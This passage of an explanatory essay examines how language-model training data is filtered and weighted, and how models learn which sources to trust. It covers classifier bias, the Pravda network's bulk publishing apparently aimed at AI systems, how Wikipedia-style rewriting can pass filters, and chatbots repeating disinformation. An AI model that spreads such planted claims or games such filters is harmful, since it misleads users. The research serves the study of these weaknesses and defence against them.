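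*DataComp-LM* also tried more traditional examples of good text. Using Wikipedia gave a score of 35.7, and a mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 gave 37.5, compared with 41.0 for the instructions and explanations. Wikipedia may well be the most accurate of these sources, but *DataComp-LM* chose among them by test scores, so accuracy mattered only as far as it raised those scores.

FineWeb-Edu used Llama 3 to score pages for educational value, with a prompt to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A small model learned to reproduce Llama 3's scores and was then applied to 15 trillion tokens. Whoever wrote the prompt probably influenced the collection more than any author whose pages are in it.

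The filter raised a model's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also left more text on education, history and politics and less on business, finance, law, entertainment and travel, so a user with a question about tenancy law may be worse off. In *DataComp-LM*'s own comparison, a larger model trained on 140 billion tokens scored 38% on MMLU with DCLM and 26% with FineWeb-Edu, where guessing would score 25%.

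### Setting proportions with small models

A classifier ranks pages within a collection, but a developer also has to set the mixture proportions, the share of training text that comes from each collection. The right share for one collection depends on the others. *DataComp-LM* tested replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and other curated sources. This raised the scores of models trained on three weaker web collections by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM, the paper's own web collection, by 1.2 points.

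OpenAI set the proportions of GPT-3's training data by its own view of quality. Developers now often train small models on different mixtures to see which mixture works best. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, that adjusts the proportions while a single small model trains, aiming for the mixture with the best worst-case result. The method used for Olmo 3, described in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), trains many small models, each on a fixed mixture.

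In its main tests, the team divided web text into 24 topics and trained each model on a different mixture of them. The models had 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each trained on 3 billion tokens. The team recommends at least three runs per topic plus three more, or 75 runs here. It tested each model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers. Ordinary scores would not be informative because very small models get too few questions right.

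For each task, the team then fitted a formula that predicts the error from the mixture:

error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … )

Each p is a topic's share of the text, each a is a fitted number for how that topic affects the task, and c is the error that no mixture can remove.

Suppose there are only two topics, code and everything else, and that a coding task has c = 0.5, with a = −2 for code and 0 for the rest. Its error is 1.50 with no code, 1.17 with 20% code and 0.95 with 40%, so each further increase in code reduces the error by less. Suppose the developer also tests on a general-knowledge task where code slightly increases the error, with a = 0.5 for code. The average error over the two tasks is lowest when code makes up 55% of the text. If the developer tests on two such general-knowledge tasks for every coding task, the best share of code falls to 28%. Whoever chooses the tests therefore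 indirectly decides how much weight each source gets.

The last step is to find the mixture with the lowest predicted average error, subject to a cap on repetition. If code makes up 5% of a pool as large as the whole training run, a cap of four passes limits code to 20% of the run. Chen and colleagues also penalize mixtures that stray far from the topics' natural sizes. The mixture with the best predicted result didn't produce the best model, because its predicted advantage came partly from errors in the predictions.

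In a longer trial, the collections changed five times and ended up as 64 topics and sources. The method improved results by about 12% over drawing text in proportion to each collection's size, and the best mixture reached the same performance in a third of the training steps.

All of this depends on small models ranking mixtures as large ones would, an assumption stated in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026). Chen and colleagues tested it on models with a billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings, but only 0.73 when the trial models had a million parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, so its makers had to extrapolate about as far again as they had checked. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny trials become inaccurate for harder tasks such as mathematics and code, because the models haven't trained long enough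 to learn them.

### Whose writing passes

If classifier scores measure quality, they should agree with other ways of judging it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. Their version correctly distinguishes Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random web pages 92% of the time.

They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The writers were all students, but they lived in very different places. In a comparison of 968 schools, the average score rose by about one percentage point for each of these differences: 14 points more of the population living in urban areas, 17 points more adults with degrees, or homes worth twice as much. Added together, these small estimated effects put the newspaper of a school in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees about 11 points ahead of one in an entirely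 rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

These and the other school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. Topic had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for topic, so some of the gap may reflect what students write about rather than how they write, though the filter would still remove more articles from the rural newspapers.

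More worryingly, Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.085) between the scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. With that many articles, the p-value implies that the share of articles that passed would differ between the two groups by no more than about two percentage points, wherever a developer set the cut-off.

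The ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate stories, so the test doesn't show how the filter treats individual false articles. It does show that the filter did not help keep out unreliable publishers. Later classifiers use different examples of good text and would need their own test.

The filter's scores also had little relation to examiners' marks, with a correlation of only 0.12 across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The question the student had answered mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored much higher than the rest.

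### Educational content or Wikipedia's style

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is meant to measure educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could raise its scores. They had an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored the original and rewritten pages with three classifiers.

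All three classifiers scored the rewritten pages higher on average. FineWeb-Edu's average rose least, by 0.30 points from 1.19. The averages from the other two, both made by Nvidia, started at almost the same level and rose by 0.43 and 0.41 points. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from failing to passing the usual cut-off of 3. That is a lot for a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, which keeps only about 9% of the text.

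Some of those changes may be justified. Facts are easier to learn from clear paragraphs than from a page of fragments and adverts, so a sensible teacher might also mark the rewritten page higher. The experiment would be stronger if people had rated both versions.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents using the prompt that FineWeb-Edu's makers had given Llama. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, which suggests that the inflation starts with the large model whose scores the classifier copies. But rewriting had changed the classifier's scores most for these documents, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

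### Whether removing bad text is enough

A defender of classifiers can reply that a filter can help without recognising good writing, whatever the developer calls the score, because most of the web is so bad that removing the worst of it would be an improvement.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering web text with a set of good examples helps largely because it moves the training data away from ordinary web text. They filtered with several such sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on school science questions. But past a certain point it made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, except when those examples were the test questions. If the filter worked by finding text like the good examples, the models should have kept getting better at predicting them.

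They also took the top 20% of web pages under one classifier, which gave them enough good text to train on without repetition. A model trained on this text got 50.1% of test questions right. They then used the text as the good examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% got 53.8%. So a filter can produce better training text than the examples that define it. The comparison doesn't show why, because the better model's text was also selected much more strictly. Training on the top 1% under the first classifier would have shown how much strictness alone contributes.

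The German experiment helps to separate the effect of removing junk from the effect of selecting the best text. One of its filters removed only incoherent text, such as jumbled words and fragments, and kept 61% of pages. A model trained on a sample of those pages averaged 36.5%, compared with 34.4% for random text. Keeping only pages that were also informative and educational raised the average to 39.2%. Removing junk accounts for a little under half of the total gain, though the split is approximate because the stricter selection also got more passes. A developer that keeps a tenth of the web removes much more than junk, including most of what those rural students wrote.

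Some of the remaining gain may come from selecting text that resembles the tests. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French and English models on pages chosen for linguistic quality instead of educational value. The models trailed most rivals on standard tests, but an AI judge tended to prefer the passages that one version wrote. The filter may not have caused the low scores. The team lists several other possible causes, and in a smaller trial its filtered English text and FineWeb-Edu were the two best of four datasets.

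The same team hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages and ranked them all with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from a set of school mathematics problems in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps this classifier's top 10% of pages will keep them all and remove nine-tenths of everything else, making them ten times as common in the training text.

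Leaked test questions probably don't explain DCLM's results. *DataComp-LM* reports that when a model was retrained without text that matched MMLU questions, its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. More likely, the classifier finds clear explanations and worked answers, which help models on tests made of such questions. That is a real benefit, but "useful for tests like these" would be a more accurate name for the classifier's score than "quality".

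### A fluent false page

None of these scores involves checking whether a claim is true. For example, an 800-word article about flu might have headings, a neutral tone and a short history of penicillin, yet conclude that antibiotics cure flu. In a 50-word forum post, a nurse might write that she keeps telling her patients antibiotics do nothing for a virus.

The false article would probably score much higher than the nurse's text. In Gururangan and colleagues' analysis of student opinion pieces, scores were about 9 points higher for each doubling of length and about 5 points lower for pieces that used "I" or "you". If the same pattern held here, the article would gain about 35 points from its length, and the nurse's text would lose about 5 for using "I". Changing "cure" to "do not cure" would make the article true but probably leave its score about the same, because nearly all of its words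 would be unchanged.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is built on a model that handles 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Godey and colleagues cut every page to that length before scoring it, so an error after the cutoff would not affect the score.

A developer can explicitly ask a model to rate documents for accuracy. Godey and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to consider factual reliability and credible sources, along with clarity, grammar and three other criteria. But Llama rated each page without looking anything up, and a much smaller model then learned to imitate its labels of low, medium and high. The smaller model can learn what reliable pages usually look like, but it has little ability to check whether a particular claim is right.

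A well-presented document is somewhat more likely to be true, because people who write carefully are often careful with their facts. This doesn't hold when someone has a reason to write falsehoods carefully.

### Publishing in bulk for AI systems

The best-documented case of this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, so researchers suspected it was aimed at AI systems.

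NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and some cited the network's own pages. Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate when they tested four chatbots for *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). Five percent of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning. They think the sites turn up mainly when a question is so obscure that few reliable pages answer it.

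NewsGuard had picked claims that the network was promoting and worded some of its questions to invite the false answer, so a higher rate is unsurprising. Neither study shows an effect on training. A chatbot that cites a page has usually found it by searching the web, and a search result can mislead a model that never trained on the page. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

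Publishing in bulk can increase a source's weight, depending on how the developer handles copies. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes removing near-copies within each of 96 crawls of the web, but not between crawls. The same article on 150 sites would therefore be reduced to about one copy per crawl, while a page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times. Godey and colleagues used an English collection that had lost 80% of its text when its makers removed near-copies across all crawls. They then repeated each page according to how many copies there had been, much as the K2-V2 team did, which would favor a network of sites that republish the same text. Near-copy matching would probably miss translations and thorough rewrites.

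The network would also have to get past the quality classifier, and rewriting would help with that too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious publishers could exploit the bias toward Wikipedia's style, but they don't report anyone doing so.

### What the EU's summary reveals

Outsiders could check some of this if developers disclosed their sources. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies must name the main public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed, user or AI-generated data, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text scraped. Small companies can provide a shorter list.

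The list of the top 10% of domains shows much of what was admitted to the training data. In OpenWebText, 1% of domains supplied three-quarters of the documents, so the top 10% would account for most of the text. A researcher could check the list for large propaganda sites, but smaller ones would be missing.

The template reveals very little about how documents are weighted. It ranks domains by how much text the company scraped, which can be very different from how much was left after filtering. It doesn't require quality scores, mixture proportions or the number of passes over the data, and it gives total size only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. A summary for GPT-3 would have named Wikipedia as a source without showing that a Wikipedia token counted seven or eight times as much as one from the general web, which is public only because OpenAI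 chose to publish the figures.

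## How a model learns which sources to believe

A model can rely on one website more than another even when both supplied equal amounts of text to the same training run. So outsiders wouldn't know which sources the finished model relies on, even if the developer published every filter, mixture proportion and number of passes.

In this section, a model "believes" a statement if it has *internalised* it, meaning that it answers related questions as though the statement were true. A model trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might be able to complete that sentence but still direct a tourist to Paris. If it directs the tourist to Rome, it has internalised the statement.

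*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models internalise more from sources that have been reliable. The researchers invented two sources that differed only in accuracy, because real sources such as Wikipedia and an anonymous forum also differ in style and subject.

### Two made-up sources

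Each source was a tag, a random string of six characters at the start of a statement. The statements were definitions that linked an alias, also a random string, to one of 4,000 famous people. If the reliable tag is "mwqzrt", a definition might look like this:

mwqzrt xyz Cleopatra

The model was Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters. It had learned facts about many of these people in pretraining, but the aliases were new to it. The team then fine-tuned it in two stages.

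| Stage | Tag | Example definition | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Five about xyz, with answers true of Cleopatra |
| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Five about abc, with answers false of Socrates |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The questions were about basic facts, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Each definition and each question was a separate training example, so the model never had a definition in its context when it answered a question. It could learn that a tag was reliable only by connecting examples from different points in training. The first stage used about 1,000 people for each tag.

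The second stage introduced about 320 new people for each tag, without indicating which definitions were true. The team then asked six questions about each new alias and counted the answers that matched its definition. For example, a model that had internalised "qwe is Curie" would answer that qwe was a scientist.

The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions with new tags, aliases and groupings of people, so the particular strings can't explain the differences. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. The first stage changed how much the model learned from later text, though nobody had designed the training to do that.

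The model learned to predict the definitions equally well under both tags. The difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions, so a developer watching the training run wouldn't have noticed it.

Tags can influence what a model believes even when they are imperfect guides. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags, but it favored the reliable one more strongly as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the team asked the model for the name behind each alias from the first stage. It was more likely to repeat a false definition with the mostly reliable tag than a true one with the mostly unreliable tag, even though it had trained on questions that contradicted the false definition and supported the true one. If real websites work the same way, a model could believe an occasional falsehood from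 a site with a good record despite evidence against it elsewhere in the data.

### Where the effect appears

Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. That makes sense, because a model can only detect a mistake in text with the unreliable tag if it has learned, say, that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom, and smaller models have learned fewer such facts.

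The team found the effect again with Llama 2 and with questions about films and books. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on puzzles about lists of numbers, and in a network that recognises images of digits. It therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to Pythia or on pretraining on ordinary text.

But the effect almost disappeared when definitions put the person's name before the alias, as in "Cleopatra xyz". This fits the *reversal curse*, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A website's good record may therefore do little to help a model use a fact if the site states it in the opposite order from the question.

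### The new tag that did better

The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. One would expect a source with no record to fall between the reliable and unreliable ones.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for names ("What is the name of xyz?"), the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags grew, as expected. But the new tag did better than both, and they say they are unsure why. When they trained on both stages' data together instead of in sequence, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

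Perhaps the first stage taught the model to connect familiar tags with facts about dates and occupations, which didn't help with direct questions about names. Whatever the reason, the experiment gives good evidence that a model believes a source with a bad record less than one with a good record, but much weaker evidence that it believes a source with a good record more than an unfamiliar one. Developers therefore can't rely on this effect to make a model wary of unfamiliar websites.

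### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean. If one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't", then a definition with the unreliable tag means that qwe isn't Curie, and the model is right not to internalise qwe as Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this explanation helpful but incomplete, since nothing in the second stage rewards the model for applying those meanings to new aliases. They also tried using the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about facts such as nationality.

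Another possibility is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. The team tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that detects information in the model's internal activity. While the model was answering a question about an alias, the probe did no better than chance at identifying which tag had introduced that alias. The model probably wasn't looking up the tag to determine whether to use the definition. It could still be retrieving definitions from only one kind of storage without representing which kind that is.

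The explanation with the most direct support concerns *gradients*. A gradient is the change to the model's parameters that a training example calls for. Suppose the gradient from a definition points north and the gradient from questions about the same alias points north-east. A step north then also improves the model's performance on the questions. If the gradient from the questions points east instead, a step north doesn't help with them.

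Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of a definition and its questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. So learning a definition with that tag would also tend to improve the answers that depend on it, without requiring a separate judgement about the source.

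The reason the gradients line up is less clear. Theory suggests that training on small batches of examples encourages this alignment, and the effect did weaken as the batches grew, almost disappearing when the model trained on all the examples at once. But the model also did worse at everything else with large batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Reliable means consistent with other text

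In this experiment, the model never had access to the truth. "Reliable" meant only that a tag's definitions matched the answers elsewhere in the training data. If most web pages claimed that antibiotics cure flu, a website that repeated the claim would help the model predict those pages, and a pharmacology site that denied it would resemble the unreliable tag. As with the nine laypeople and the specialist, the majority would outweigh the expert, even though no one had counted votes.

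Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers might teach models which sources to trust, but warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could make bad sources seem consistent. They also note that they used only toy datasets. On the web, thousands of sources overlap, copy one another and are right about some subjects and wrong about others, so the effect could be much weaker there or depend on features other than the source.

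Later work has found that models can also keep track of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another. The model's average internal activity for names from each dataset reflected the order of training. A probe could tell early names from late ones about 90% of the time, and after some extra training the model itself could report a name's training stage about 80% of the time. This matters when sources contradict each other, because a model that can tell old information from new could favour one over the other. The experiment does not show that the model uses this information to settle disagreements.

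A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), presents the two findings together as examples of abilities that ordinary training produces without anyone aiming for them. It argues that people need to understand such abilities to assess the risks of more powerful systems. The finding about order means that the date a document enters training could matter as well as its source.

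### Labelling the source on purpose

Ordinary pretraining gives the model text without identifying its source. A developer who wants the model to learn about sources could attach a *source label*, such as a web address, to each document.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the address of each document's website before the text. The model learns to predict only the document, not the address. For the last 10%, MeCo leaves out the addresses so that the model gets used to working without them.

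A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. When trained without web addresses, it averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. This comparison is the basis for the claim that MeCo gets the same result with a third less data.

The gain was uneven. Two tests, one of elementary science and one of common misconceptions, account for 8.5 of the 10 points the model gained in total across the ten tests. Scores fell on three others. Gao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each experiment, and a one-point average gain from a single pair of runs would be weak evidence by itself. But MeCo also helped at three other model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and on two other collections of web text, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

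Keeping the addresses in until the end of training hurt the model's performance on test questions without them. It averaged 50.3% on those questions because it had never trained on text without an address.

### Scrambled addresses

The model might benefit from knowing that a page is from Wikipedia, or only from knowing which pages come from the same website. To test which, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every page from a given website. They also tried several other labels.

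| What came before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| The website's address | 56.7% |
| The page's full address | 56.8% |
| Only the address's ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| A random string for each website | 56.7% |
| A short description of the topic, written by an AI model | 56.6% |

The scrambled addresses worked as well as the real ones, so the model didn't need to recognise the website's name. It may still have learned about the websites' quality, because a string that always appears before careful articles can become a sign of careful articles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random strings too, and their model still learned which one to rely on.

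The topic descriptions contain no information about who wrote a page, yet they helped about as much as the addresses. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from sorting the text into groups, whatever the groups are. Gao and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may learn to give useful groups priority, or it may organise what it learns more neatly without learning which groups are better.

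An earlier experiment with invented biographies supports the idea of priority. As Gao and colleagues describe it, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed the biographies with unrelated text and found that models remembered more of them when each began with a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li took this to mean that models can identify knowledge-rich sources on their own. But the experiment used only two kinds of text, and the biographies differed from the other text in usefulness, not in truth.

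### Steering with an address

Labels can also influence a model after training. Gao and colleagues tested the MeCo model on common-sense questions. It scored 54.7% with no web address before the questions, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model much less likely to produce toxic text.

The trivia site's address may have helped by prompting the model to produce short questions and short answers, the same format as the test, rather than because the model trusts the site more. An invented address for a quiz site also helped, even though no such site existed for the model to have learned to trust.

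A web address in a prompt is poor evidence of where the text came from, because anyone can type Wikipedia's address above a false paragraph. A developer who trains a model to respond to labels needs to control who can write them.

### When labels make a model worse

MeCo's tests put five worked examples before each question. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labels can do serious harm when prompts are much shorter than in those tests.

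The researchers trained models on sentences from artificial grammars, which let them control exactly what a label revealed. Five choices, each between two rules, determined a sentence's structure, making 32 possible grammars. In training, half the sentences had labels that revealed some or all of these choices, and the other half had blanks instead. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

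| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

With only five symbols, the labelled models almost always failed. A probe showed that this was because the models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar about as well as guessing at that point, while the unlabelled model had often identified it. With 25 symbols, the models trained with three labels did somewhat better than the unlabelled ones.

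Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that helps to explain this. A model without labels has to predict the next word by considering every source that the text might have come from:

P(next word) = sum over sources of P(next word, given the text so far and the source) × P(source, given the text so far)

A label tells the model the source, so the model gets less practice at estimating the last term. It needs that skill when the label is missing and the prompt is short.

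The formula also shows how a prompt's style can change an answer. Suppose a sentence begins "For flu, antibiotics are", and the next word is "useless" 90% of the time on Wikipedia and 40% of the time on a forum. If the text so far makes Wikipedia 75% likely to be the source, the model gives "useless" a probability of 78%. If a few chatty sentences lower the chance of Wikipedia to 10%, the probability of "useless" drops to 45%, even though those sentences contain no evidence about antibiotics.

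It isn't clear how much of Higuchi and colleagues' result applies to MeCo. They mixed labelled and unlabelled sentences throughout training, whereas MeCo ends with a period of training without labels, which may restore the missing skill. Five words of English can also reveal far more about their source than five symbols of an artificial grammar. In both studies, though, labels didn't make models better at predicting ordinary unlabelled text. A developer considering labels should test the model on short questions, because many people ask chatbots short questions.

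Castillo and colleagues suggest a different remedy. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the text it should produce through a separate input that the text can't alter. It resisted attempts to steer it off course that worked on comparable models. The work shows how a developer could protect a label from whoever writes the prompt. It doesn't show whether the model would believe the right sources, because the descriptions cover what the text is like and not who wrote it.

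### The SMeL Test

Many chatbots now search the web and answer from the pages they find, so they have to judge sources in the prompt as well. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checks whether models do this sensibly. SMeL stands for "synthetic media literacy".

Researchers had GPT-4o write documents in the styles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial rants. The documents were about made-up government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could already know the answers. Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown, and the prompts also included irrelevant pages. The researchers told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

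There were three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. In the second, a good source and a bad one gave slightly different figures, and the model was supposed to use the good one. In the third, the model had to summarise a topic from a good and a bad source without using anything found only in the bad one. The table shows how often models failed when the bad source was 4chan and the good source, if there was one, was *Britannica*.

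| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from a bad source | 91% | 100% | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| Choose between conflicting figures | 18% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Leave the bad source out of a summary | 46% | 20% | 7% | 24% | 41% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always picked *Britannica* over 4chan, yet it nearly always repeated claims from 4chan when it had no other source. The model could rank the sources, but the ranking didn't show when a source was too poor to use at all. Under the log formula, a source that is no better than chance has a weight of zero and should leave the question open. With only a ranking, that source decides the answer whenever it is the only one available.

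When asked, all the models ranked the sources sensibly. In the tasks, Reddit misled them most easily, followed by fan fiction, while 4chan and the unattributed rants misled them least. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, especially at choosing between conflicting figures. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

Even the reasoning models could identify a source as bad and still repeat its claims. In one case, Gemini described a piece of fan fiction as creative writing that needed corroboration. It then mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in that story, and named the programme in its final summary.

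### How to read the failure rates

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a small contradiction such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed on 24% of the pairs it was given, but it rarely gave a wrong answer. It answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which counts as a failure in this test. When asked to explain, it tended to answer that Reuters was more trustworthy and that it didn't know because the two articles disagreed. Answering "I don't know" is too cautious here, but a user would probably mind it less than a false answer.

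The task with only a bad source also tests instruction-following as much as judgement. The instructions told the models to decline if they weren't confident, and many models have trouble ignoring text they are given, whatever its source. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that better instruction-following might raise the scores. In ordinary use, an answer such as "a 4chan post says $9.5 billion, but I can't confirm it" could be more helpful than declining to answer.

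The models in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the exact rates mainly describe models of that period. The distinction between rating a source correctly and acting on the rating is more likely to last, because a developer who checked only the ratings would have passed all of these models.

### Learning from a source and reading one

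A bad page in the training data changes the model's parameters, so its influence remains after the page is taken offline. If the page is in a prompt instead, it affects one conversation, and a developer can remove it or tell the model to ignore it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two situations using the same tags. In one version of their experiment, they put each definition directly before its question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, including for aliases it had never trained on. This is ordinary use of the prompt, since the prompt contains both the definition and its tag. The model had learned a rule for reading tagged definitions, and the new definitions didn't change its parameters.

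A model can name a source that appears in its prompt, and the user can then judge whether to believe that source. But the model may not have kept a record of which source in its training data a claim came from. In the main experiment, the probe couldn't recover which tag had introduced an alias, even though the tag had affected how well the model learned the alias. Asking a model why it makes a claim is therefore a poor way to find out which source it learned the claim from.

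A good score on judging sources in the prompt is also weak evidence that a model weighed sources well during pretraining, and vice versa. A model could dismiss every 4chan post in its prompt and still repeat a false claim it learned from 4chan during pretraining. MeCo's tests don't show which of two conflicting sources a model came to believe, because they measure general knowledge.

A developer could test directly whether source labels teach a model which sources to believe. They would invent some facts and add conflicting versions of them to the training data, some from websites with good records and some from websites with bad ones. Half of the training runs would include source labels and half would not. The developer would then ask each model about the facts without mentioning any website. If the models usually gave the better website's version, and did so more often after training with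 labels, the labels would have taught them which sources to believe as well as how to sort text by source.

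## Choosing the best source or pooling many

For numerical estimates, using only the best source is often a mistake, even when a developer knows which one it is, because adding a worse source can still improve the answer.

Suppose two economists, Ines and Jack, forecast next year's inflation. Neither is too high or too low on average. Ines's errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and Jack's of 2, and their errors are independent.

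### The weights that minimise error

If the developer gives Ines's forecast a weight of w and Jack's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the pooled forecast (its average squared error) is

variance = w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²

The slope of this expression is 2w − 8(1 − w), which is zero when w = 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Ines alone has a variance of 1, and a plain average of the two forecasts has a variance of 1.25. Jack is by far the worse forecaster, but giving his forecast a small weight helps because his error offsets some of Ines's when they err in opposite directions.

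With more sources, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to 1 divided by its variance, as long as the errors are independent. The log-odds rule is the equivalent for yes-or-no votes.

If Ines and Jack read the same reports, their errors will probably be correlated. This adds the term 2w(1 − w) × correlation × 1 × 2 to the variance and changes the best weights.

| Correlation between errors | Best weights (Ines, Jack) | Variance with best weights | Variance of plain average |
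|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33, −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Jack's forecast gets no weight at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.8, its weight is negative, because his errors tend to be exaggerated versions of hers. If he forecasts higher inflation than she does, her forecast is probably too high as well, and the developer should go below it.

Correlation also limits what a crowd can do. The average of n equally good sources has a variance of

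(variance of one source) × (correlation + (1 − correlation) / n)

The average forecast of five independent forecasters like Jack has an error variance of 0.8, which is lower than Ines's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, it takes seven of them to beat her. Once the correlation reaches 0.25, she does at least as well as the average of any number of them.

### Why equal weights often win

The developer doesn't know these standard deviations and has to estimate them from past forecasts. Suppose it has five forecasts from each economist, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and it weights each economist by the inverse of their average squared error. The pooled forecast then has a variance of about 0.93 on average, which is still better than the plain average but barely better than Ines alone.

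If Jack is nearly as good as Ines, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the best possible variance is 0.59 and the plain average gives 0.61. The estimated weights give about 0.69, because five forecasts are little evidence of which economist is better and the weights mostly reflect luck. Weighting is therefore worth doing when sources differ a lot or the developer has a long record for each.

Correlations between sources make the problem worse. Ten sources have 45 pairwise correlations, and a developer that misjudges a few of them can give a good source a negative weight. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, cites a 2010 result by Davis-Stober and others that equal weights have less variance than weights fitted to past data by least squares, the standard method. Equal weights may be wrong, but they don't change with every new sample. The same trade-off appeared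 in tests of Cooke's classical model, where performance weights lost much of their advantage on held-back questions.

### Averaging a few good sources

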